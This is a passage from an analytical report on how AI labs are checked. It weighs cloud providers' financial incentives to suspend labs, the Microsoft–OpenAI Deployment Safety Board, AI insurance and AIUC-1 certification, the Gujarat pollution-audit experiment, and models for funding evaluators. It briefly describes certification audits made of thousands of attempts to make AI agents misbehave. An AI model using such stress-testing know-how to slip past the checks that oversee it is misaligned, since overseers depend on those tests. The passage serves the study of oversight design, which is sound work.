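Microsoft could lose much more on its shares in OpenAI than in revenue. Parameter, a financial news site, reported that a 27% stake was worth $135bn in October 2025, which values OpenAI at $500bn. At that valuation, Microsoft's present 25% stake would be worth $125bn. If the suspension lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would lose $12.5bn, almost four times the lost revenue.

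A permanent break would be far more expensive:

| What Microsoft could lose | 30-day suspension | Permanent break |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.3bn | About $40bn in the first year |
| Value of its OpenAI shares | $12.5bn if OpenAI loses 10% of its value | $62.5bn if OpenAI loses half |
| Unpaid bills, $7.2bn in September 2026 | Late payment | Up to $7.2bn |
| Backlog | Little, if OpenAI returns | $218bn to $281bn |

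The rows overlap because the $40bn is also part of the backlog. The falls in OpenAI's value are invented. The table also leaves out the harm to Microsoft's own products, many of which use OpenAI's models. A provider could avoid some of these losses by stopping a single training run and leaving the lab's finished models available to customers. That would be a more proportionate response to most dangers, and a more believable threat.

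Debt is a relatively small problem for Microsoft. Its total debt fell from $43.2bn in June 2025 to $40.3bn in March 2026, while its backlog grew by about $260bn. It has paid for new data centres mostly from its own cash and through leases, which the debt figure excludes. If OpenAI left, Microsoft would still have to pay for the buildings. But its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in July that about two-thirds of the quarter's capital spending went on chips and other short-lived equipment, which the company can stop buying if demand falls.

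Oracle and CoreWeave are less free to suspend a lab. In February 2026 Oracle announced plans to raise between $45bn and $50bn that year, through debt and new shares, to build computing capacity for OpenAI and other customers. CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips and its customers' contracts, so suspending a large customer could undermine the security for its loans. Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI, but a smaller provider might not. This is a simpler advantage of size than the one DeAngelo described for auditors.

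### What the contracts contain

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, obtained documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the providers gained significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the labs' revenue. They also gained certain rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to be the exclusive supplier of some services.

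The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a provider invests $10bn and the lab has to spend $8bn of it on the provider's computing. The provider gets shares in the lab, and most of its cash comes back as revenue. If it suspends the lab, it interrupts that revenue and lowers the value of those shares.

The staff warned that such terms could weaken competition by making it harder for labs to switch providers and by leaving other AI companies short of computing and skilled people. They also noted that the partnerships gave providers sensitive technical and business information about the labs, which rivals don't have.

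A provider with a right to be consulted may learn of a risky decision before any evaluator does, which could be useful for safety too. But it obtained that right to protect an investment, and it has no general duty to tell the public what it learns. Competition policy may also discourage providers from supervising labs more closely. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023, but withdrew in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

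### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has held one formal safety role at OpenAI, through the joint Deployment Safety Board that the two companies set up in 2021 to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had to review any model that passed capability thresholds the companies had agreed on, and that it had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

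Microsoft committed the best-documented breach of the process. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India with an early form of GPT-4 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, but later confirmed that part of the test had, and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

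OpenAI's leaders also seem to have treated the board casually. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three disputed changes to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the records and found that the safety board had approved only one. According to Hagey, Altman later told a senior colleague that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, but the company's top lawyer denied it.

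In the India episode, Microsoft had a reason to hurry apart from its cloud business, because it wanted to use the new model in its own search engine. This differs from the usual worry that a provider will be too timid to confront its customer. A joint board could help if one company were more cautious than the other, but here both stood to gain from an early release.

There is too little public information to judge the board overall. Neither company appears to have published the board's decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it delayed or changed a release. Even a board that worked well might leave little public evidence. The board's role since the companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025 is also unclear.

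### When providers have cut off customers

Cloud providers sometimes suspend customers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because it considered Parler unable to remove posts that encouraged violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israel was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

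Both companies acted under their ordinary terms of use, without a special AI law. But neither customer brought in anything close to $10bn a quarter, and neither provider owned 25% of its customer. The Israeli case also shows how little providers may know about what their customers do. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's content. Journalists had to point out the problem, and an evaluator would probably have to tell Microsoft if a lab's model was dangerous.

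No comparable suspension of a leading lab is publicly known. That alone isn't evidence of favouritism, since providers may never have had sufficient grounds and may raise smaller problems privately. In July 2026, answering an investor's question about the choice of models, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that the biggest lesson of the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face was that "you can't depend on any one model". That was mild criticism of OpenAI, but also an argument for buying a range of models through Microsoft.

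### Why providers may be freer than they look

The lab also needs the provider. Hood told investors that demand for Azure exceeded supply and that Microsoft's infrastructure was "pretty fungible", meaning it can serve other customers and models. While computing is scarce, OpenAI would struggle to replace what it gets from Microsoft, but Microsoft could rent much of the same capacity to someone else. This lowers two quantities in the first section's inequality, the chance that the lab leaves and the provider's loss if it does.

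This is a strong reason not to treat OpenAI's 32% to 41% share of the backlog as a measure of its power over Microsoft. It applies less to Oracle, which would have to find new buyers for an enormous amount of computing. It also depends on the shortage lasting. Even if Microsoft found new customers for the chips, that would not protect the value of its shares in OpenAI.

Some providers also compete with the labs they supply, and a provider that can replace a lab's models has less to fear from a dispute with that lab. Google develops its own Gemini models while supplying computing to Anthropic. Microsoft released more than a dozen of its own models in the spring of 2026 and told investors that one of them could handle the most common tasks in Excel about as well as GPT-5.6, at a much lower cost. Nadella described a system in which "every model is substitutable".

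Competition could, however, make a provider too willing to act. If Google suspended Anthropic over a safety problem, it would also disable a rival, and Anthropic could plausibly accuse it of using safety as a pretext. Google might have to show its evidence of the problem to a court or a competition authority. A government order based on an independent evaluator's findings would be easier to defend, and the provider's interests would influence the decision less.

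Labs have also spread their business among several providers. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing in October 2025, and OpenAI signed a $38bn contract with Amazon a few days later. A change in April 2026 gave OpenAI more freedom to work with Amazon's cloud, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. In the contracts mentioned here, OpenAI promised roughly $610bn to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, with about 41% going to Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore survive a suspension by Microsoft more easily than before, at least once the other providers have built the computing capacity they promised.

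This should also make each provider less dependent on any one lab, but the contracts are so large that OpenAI may account for a third or more of the backlog at three providers at once. If one provider suspended OpenAI, the others could gain business by taking over OpenAI's work, just as lenient rating agencies gained the deals that stricter ones refused. A rule requiring every provider to honour a suspension would remove that opportunity.

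Cloud providers can't cut off a lab that owns its computers. Google DeepMind trains its models on its parent company's machines, so only Google could suspend its access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced plans for dedicated data centres, and the more of these they control themselves, the less of their work a cloud provider will be able to stop.

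## Insurers of AI labs and their customers

An insurer can lose money by failing to act against a dangerous lab, because it has to pay if the lab causes harm, whereas a cloud provider loses money by acting. Some researchers therefore hope that insurers could oversee labs better than companies that only earn fees from them. This depends on how much of the harm insurers would cover, and in late 2026 they would cover only a tiny part of the worst harm a lab could cause.

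### Why an insurer has a reason to inspect

Suppose a company believes it has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost $100m. Its average loss would be $2m a year, so an insurer that charges $3m a year to cover it would have $1m left, on average, for expenses and profit.

If the insurer spends $0.4m on an inspection, it may find that the true chance is 4%. The average payout is then $4m, so the policy loses money at a $3m premium. The insurer can raise the price, refuse cover, or insist that the company fix the problem first. If the fix cuts the chance to 1%, the average payout falls to $1m. The insurer therefore profits from finding the fault, whereas an evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same either way.

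Insurers have other ways to influence their clients. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven, including contract terms, advice on preventing losses, claims handling, and contact with public regulators.

An evaluator that hides a problem usually suffers only if someone finds out. An insurer has to pay any resulting claim even if everyone thinks its inspection was honest, so it also has a reason to guard against unconscious bias.

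### Where the incentive runs out

Liability insurance covers only what the client legally owes. If the courts would not hold a lab responsible for some kind of harm, its insurer has no financial reason to prevent that harm. Insurers also limit payouts, exclude certain losses, and often pass much of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.

The table shows how these terms change the value of an inspection that costs $0.4m and cuts the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 1%. The figures are invented.

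| Harm and policy | Average harm avoided per year | Insurer's average saving | Worth inspecting, for the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m of harm, fully covered | $1m | $1m | Yes |
| $10bn of harm, payout capped at $100m | $100m | $1m | Yes |
| As above, with a reinsurer bearing 80% of the payout | $100m | $0.2m | No |
| As above, but the policy excludes this kind of harm | $100m | $0 | No |

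Even in the second case, the insurer would not pay for a $2m inspection, although the inspection would prevent $100m of harm a year on average. A reinsurer could demand an inspection as a condition of sharing the risk, but it usually knows less about the client than the insurer does.

Competition weakens the incentive further when the harm is rare. If the chance of a claim is 4% a year, an insurer that skips the inspection has an 82% chance of going five years without paying a claim. During that time it can undercut more careful insurers and take their clients. There are only a few leading labs, so an insurer that specialised in them could not easily replace one that left. Competition lowered the quality of credit ratings for similar reasons.

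Insurance can also make the client less careful, since the insurer will pay for some of its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces overall harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. Trout sees the most potential where companies already have too little reason to be careful. For example, a lab that could cause $100bn of harm but has only $20bn to lose may ignore the other $80bn. Customers punish a company for faulty products but have less reason to punish it for accidents that hurt strangers, so Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophic accidents of this kind.

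Insurers don't necessarily want less harm in the world, either. An insurer that keeps 10% of its premiums as profit earns more when risks and premiums are high. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers can gain from greater risk, as in cyber insurance, where ransom payments encourage more attacks, which increase demand for cover. An insurer can want a dangerous industry and still inspect each client carefully, because it can prefer its own clients to be the safe ones.

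### Cover for businesses that use AI

Most AI insurance now on sale covers businesses that use AI or build products on it, such as a bank with a chatbot, rather than the labs that supply the models.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Its own specialists examine each system first. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly when Armilla first assesses it. If the figure later drops to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. The insurers therefore have to test the system at the start, but because the policy covers deterioration, it would not necessarily cover a system that had always been dangerous.

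Small businesses can buy simpler cover. According to the anonymous website agentinsured-eu, HSB launched a policy in March 2026 that covers injuries, property damage and some advertising claims caused by a business's use of AI. HSB, which belongs to Munich Re, became known in the nineteenth century for inspecting the steam boilers it insured, a classic example of an insurer preventing accidents.

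Many other insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

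Paul Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies by November 2026. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what these exclusions cover. Businesses now use AI to write advertisements and screen job applicants, so a broad exclusion could affect claims that have little to do with the technology. Many policies still don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that this could also lead to disputes.

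Insurers have good reason to be wary even of careful clients, because clients who use the same AI model could all make claims at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $5m of cover, and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about ten a year, or $50m. If they all depend on a single flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims, or $5bn. The average is still $50m a year, but an insurer collecting $80m a year in premiums would need more than 60 years of premiums to cover the $5bn. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses.

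The public can't learn much about any particular lab from a blanket exclusion. The insurer refuses to cover the safest model and the most dangerous one alike, so neither lab gains anything by improving. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, as saying that standard cybersecurity measures would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. If that is right, insurers have a further reason for caution because they can't simply reuse the checks they already know, though her company benefits if they believe it.

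An insurer that covers a lab's customers may still be freer to confront the lab than one that covers the lab itself. After paying a customer's claim, an insurer can often sue whoever caused the loss. If a faulty model harmed a bank, the bank's insurer could therefore sue the lab, unless the bank's contract with the lab prevented it. The insurer would have a strong interest in proving that the model was at fault.

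### How labs cover themselves

Labs have some insurance, but far less than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks with Aon's help, although one of its sources put the figure lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can be a sensible way to save for lawsuits, but it couldn't act as an independent check on the lab because the lab would control it.

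Anthropic described a similar situation to investors when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. It said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*), and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise for a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The warning is consistent with what insurers say, though it isn't a forecast, since companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such documents.

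Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5bn settlement with authors whose books it had copied, so it had to pay part of the settlement from its own funds, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement equalled about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3bn in the first half of 2026. A lab of that size can survive quite large lawsuits without insurance, so an insurer's refusal to cover it wouldn't force it to change its behaviour.

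The same filing shows that the risks of labs and their customers overlap. Anthropic has promised to cover certain losses for some customers, with no upper limit. A fault that harmed many customers at once could therefore leave Anthropic with a single very large loss, the kind insurers most want to avoid.

### AIUC and AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, combines inspection and insurance more closely than most. It wrote AIUC-1, a set of more than 50 requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, reliability and data protection. A company that sells an agent can have it certified and then buy insurance for it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, did both. Its co-founder Mati Staniszewski presented the certificate as a way to help businesses use its agents with confidence (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance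 with AIUC-1 Certification*).

AIUC tests the agents and issues the certificates, while an outside audit firm gathers other evidence and writes reports. Schellman, the first such auditor, says a certification involves thousands of attempts, based on real incidents, to make the agent misbehave. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, so an agent that deteriorates after its yearly audit may soon lose its certificate.

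The company seeking certification chooses and pays its auditor, decides which agent to submit, and has some freedom to decide what counts as an agent. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement with the issuer-pays model of credit ratings. It also cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step because the same company writes the standard, tests against it, grants certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible.

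AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. The rating agencies had no such stake, since they kept their fees even when a bond with an inflated rating defaulted and investors lost their money.

The strength of this reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. A startup that launched with $15m from investors can't pay many large claims by itself, so established insurers presumably bear most of the risk. If AIUC bore 10% of a $10m claim, it would lose $1m. If it earned only a commission, a claim would cost it nothing directly, though the insurers behind it might stop trusting its judgement. AIUC does not appear to have published how it divides losses with them. That split would be better evidence of its independence than the fees it charges for certificates.

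Several people behind AIUC have ties to labs. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to be METR's chief operating officer. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman's investment firm led AIUC's $15m funding round and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took part. Friedman had just joined Meta to help lead its AI work.

For now, these ties matter less than they would at an evaluator of labs, because AIUC mostly certifies products built by other companies. They would matter more if AIUC insured labs, or if its tests showed that agents built on one lab's model failed more often than agents built on other models. Mann presumably has far more money in Anthropic than in AIUC, so he would lose money from a finding that damaged Claude, even if it made AIUC look independent. But a small investor seldom has much influence over a company's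 findings.

Trout, who works at AIUC, recommends that governments require labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a specialised insurer. AIUC could benefit from such a law. In his article, Trout discloses his job and says that the company did not fund the research. He also thanks Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz, leading scholars on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, for their comments.

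Some supporters of AI insurance want it to speed up AI adoption. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes ways to make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake". Cover that depends on good safety practices could both restrain AI and speed up its adoption, since customers adopt a product more readily if they trust it. But an insurer meant to speed up adoption has a reason not to refuse many clients.

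### How much one lab could pay

No lab appears to have disclosed what it pays for AI cover. At an assumed rate of 5%, which is plausible for a new and poorly understood risk, OpenAI's reported $300m of cover would cost $15m a year. Munich Re had insurance revenue of about €61bn in 2024, so losing such a client would hardly affect it. At Lloyd's, several insurers would probably share the policy, and each would depend on it even less.

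A specialist insurer would depend far more on the same $15m, which equals everything AIUC raised in its first funding round. If the specialist collected $30m from all its other clients, the lab would provide a third of its premiums, more than twice the 15% threshold for accountants. The large insurers that would depend least on a lab also have the least reason to develop expertise in AI, because they can protect themselves more cheaply by excluding the risk.

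An insurer also needs information that only the lab has, such as records of near misses and the results of internal tests. A lab could withhold it from an insurer it considered too strict, but the insurer, unlike METR, can charge a higher premium when information is missing. The public would seldom learn of either decision, because insurers normally keep their inspections and prices confidential.

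### What older kinds of insurance suggest

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers as regulators in 2012. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they argued that regulators need good information and a motive to use it. They said government officials have no general advantage in information and aren't paid for performance. An insurer collects accident data from thousands of clients and loses money if it misreads that data. Supporters point to insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws.

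Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of this only limits a problem that insurance itself creates. Insurance makes clients less careful, and insurers use inspections and deductibles to counter that. Showing that an insured factory is safer after an inspection doesn't show that it is safer than it would have been without insurance. They also argued that insurers face serious obstacles to doing more. For example, an insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop competitors from using the results.

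Cyber insurance supports much of their argument. Insurers competed hard for this growing market in the 2010s, and many asked clients only basic questions about their security. Then ransomware attacks surged. According to the rating agency Fitch, claims and related legal costs on standalone cyber policies in the United States rose from an average of 42% of premiums over the previous five years to 73% in 2020. Prices more than doubled in 2021, and insurers began to demand precautions such as extra login checks and secure backups.

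Insurers used their power only after losing a lot of money. Premiums began to fall again in 2023, which again tempted insurers to ask fewer questions. Insurers can learn from losses tolerably well when each loss is survivable, but if AI caused a catastrophe, the first large claim would come too late.

Insurers also sometimes made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in 2023 that insurers often sent clients to lawyers who discouraged investigators from writing full reports, because a report could help someone suing the client. The wish to avoid paying claims, which usually encourages insurers to prevent harm, gave them a reason to hide evidence in these cases.

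Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. Like AI, it had few operators, little early data and potentially enormous losses. In 1957 American insurers could offer only $60m of liability cover for each reactor, even after pooling, and the government promised up to $500m more. Ordinary policies excluded nuclear accidents, much as many now exclude AI. Today a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides $500m of cover per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to a total of about $16bn.

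The pool sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums partly based on what they find. It also holds back some of the premiums and refunds them years later if claims have been low. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argued that insurers of catastrophic AI risks would likewise have to pool their funds, which would stop them from competing for customers by being lenient. They would also share the benefits of safety research, removing one of the obstacles that Abraham and Schwarcz describe.

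It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to its insurers, because government inspectors also work permanently at each American plant and their agency can shut a reactor down. The law also requires operators to have insurance. AI labs have no comparable regulator and can go without insurance. An insurance pool for AI might inspect labs just as carefully, but if the law didn't require labs to buy from it, the most reckless lab would be the most likely to stay out.

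With such a requirement, fee dependence would matter much less. If five labs contributed equally, each would provide 20% of the pool's premiums. That is above the limits in other professions, but no lab could punish the pool by going elsewhere. Trout's preferred version is a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, so the labs would jointly own the company that checks them. Each would have a reason to object if another took risks that all of them might have to pay for, but they would also share an interest in keeping premiums low and the insurer's demands modest.

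## Who should pay instead, and the Gujarat experiment

A compulsory insurance pool would stop a lab from switching to a more lenient checker. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a similar idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The four economists took the choice of auditor away from the factories, paid the auditors from a common fund, and had other experts repeat some of the measurements.

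### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced them to make up for weak government inspections. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to audit it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

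The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

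### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditors.
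- Every auditor received the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

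Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent ones.

### What the auditors and the plants did

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles such as dust and soot, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges placed only 19% in that range. A result just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously good.

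Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the legal limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. This comparison is much cleaner than the one between Andersen's accounting specialists and its Enron team.

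The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

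Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants and from reductions in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since honest audits made plants cleaner mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

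### Which change mattered most

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test each change alone. There are some clues about their individual effects, however.

Auditors became more truthful in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, even though the plants were getting cleaner. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the rise.

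The repeated readings seem to have mattered too. In the last season, auditors whose work had recently been checked under the new rules became more accurate even at plants that still paid them directly. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it is right, the fear of being caught can improve an audit even when the client pays for it, as PCAOB inspections seem to do in American financial auditing.

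The researchers also explain why each change might have failed alone. An auditor with a generous fixed fee could keep the money and still skip the measurements if nobody checked. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business despite some checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

Proposals for AI often focus on moving the money into a central pool. The Gujarat experiment is no evidence that a central pool would work without random assignment and repeated tests.

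### Gujarat after the experiment

In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved a reform based on the study, and it introduced the reform in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the officials can choose who audits a plant. The plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. Gujarat therefore concluded that plants could pay as long as they didn't control who audited them or how much the auditor earned.

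The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the result was too obvious to need a long and expensive experiment. He called the old system a straw man, because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The experiment did compare a good system with a very bad one, but it also measured how much the good one helped. He accepted that this evidence had helped reformers overcome resistance inside the regulator.

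India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also call for random assignment, according to TaxTMI, a tax and legal website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs to rotate auditors, pool their payment and impose real penalties for false reports. It adds that nearly a fifth of the posts at the central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025, so there may be too few officials to act on honest audits.

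### Why AI labs are a harder case

There is no sign that AI evaluators make up results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did, so better incentives couldn't reduce false reports by anything like 80%. Any bias at an AI evaluator is more likely to affect what it agrees to test and how it words its doubts, and repeating a measurement wouldn't reveal that bias.

Some AI tests would be easier to repeat than a pollution reading. Wastewater changes from day to day, but a lab can preserve an exact copy of a model for a second team. Judgements are harder to check. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a second team might have reached a quite different estimate without either team being careless. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with the second team, they might start guessing what it would conclude.

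Gujarat's regulator also had the power to punish plants, and in the year before the study it cut off utilities to about 10% of them. Even so, about 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rules covered them. A lab that can refuse an evaluator without penalty has even less reason to cooperate. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

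### Six ways to pay for AI checks

The party that pays a checker matters less if it can't choose the checker or dismiss it. The main proposals for AI differ in who would have those powers:

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who picks the checker | Who can end the work | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | A nonprofit, from labs that join | The fund | The fund, or a lab that leaves | On the largest contributors |
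| Compulsory levy | A public body, from all large labs | The public body or a lottery | The public body | On politicians who set the levy |
| Government evaluators | The treasury | The government | The government, or a lab that refuses access | On ministers and their priorities |
| Philanthropy | A foundation or the evaluator | The evaluator, if the lab agrees | The donor, or the lab by withdrawing access | On donors and their investments |
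| Customers, investors or insurers | The payer or a group of payers | The payer, if the lab agrees | The payer, or the lab by withdrawing access | On what the payer wants to know |
| Direct payment with safeguards | The checker, from the lab | The lab | The lab, at least when the contract expires | On the lab's next contract |

In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a detailed plan for a pooled fund by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie. They suggested that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, would bring together the first members and provide some of the initial money.

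A voluntary fund can still be vulnerable if a contributor threatens to leave. Suppose five labs contribute $50m, $40m, $30m, $20m and $10m. If the largest contributor left over a harsh report, the fund would lose a third of its income, and every evaluator it paid might lose funding. That risk could make the fund's managers cautious on behalf of all the evaluators. Requiring members to give several years' notice, or to pay in advance, would make the threat much weaker.

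A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would remove it almost entirely, because a lab couldn't stop paying. Illinois has created a small levy for AI under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which will make large developers share the state's costs of administering the law. The levy doesn't pay for audits, but a future law could extend it to cover them.

Governments can also employ evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year, far more than its American counterpart has. These evaluators don't need future contracts from the labs. But they still need the labs' permission to test unreleased models where no law requires access, and they may find it awkward to criticise a company that their government hopes will help the economy. The government may also be one of the lab's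 customers.

Philanthropic donors already support METR and others, but they can change their minds, and some have invested in labs. An endowment would protect an evaluator better than yearly grants. To spend $20m a year indefinitely at a 4% spending rate, the evaluator would need a $500m endowment, and it would have to avoid investing that money in AI companies.

Businesses that buy AI could also pay for checks. They have good reason to want accurate results, but mostly about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its customers' data, but might pay little to learn whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. A business could also wait for a competitor to pay and then use the results, much as investors once read rating books that other people had bought.

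Prospective investors want to find every fault, because faults lower the price of the shares. Once they own shares, they would lose money if the faults became public. They may therefore pay for an honest assessment and then have a strong reason to keep it private. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as more promising payers, though this could be true only for harm that their policies cover.

Direct payment is the easiest arrangement to set up. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it says it would prefer is not available. The best safeguard for direct payment may be a long contract that the lab cannot end early. In the inequality d × V > e × L, this lowers d, the chance that an adverse finding makes the checker lose its client. That chance rises again as the contract nears its end. A ban on renewal would prevent the rise, but the next checker would have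 to learn everything from scratch.

### What a levy might cost

Suppose five large labs have total revenue of $100bn a year. Checking each lab takes 30 full-time people, at $500,000 per person including computing and other costs, which comes to $15m a year. As in Gujarat, a separate team repeats 20% of the work, for another $3m. Running the system costs $2m per lab. The total is $20m per lab, or $100m for all five, which is 0.1% of their revenue.

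A levy could divide this cost in proportion to revenue or equally:

| Lab's yearly revenue | Levy at 0.1% of revenue | Equal share | Equal share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45bn | $45m | $20m | 0.04% |
| $35bn | $35m | $20m | 0.06% |
| $12bn | $12m | $20m | 0.17% |
| $6bn | $6m | $20m | 0.33% |
| $2bn | $2m | $20m | 1% |

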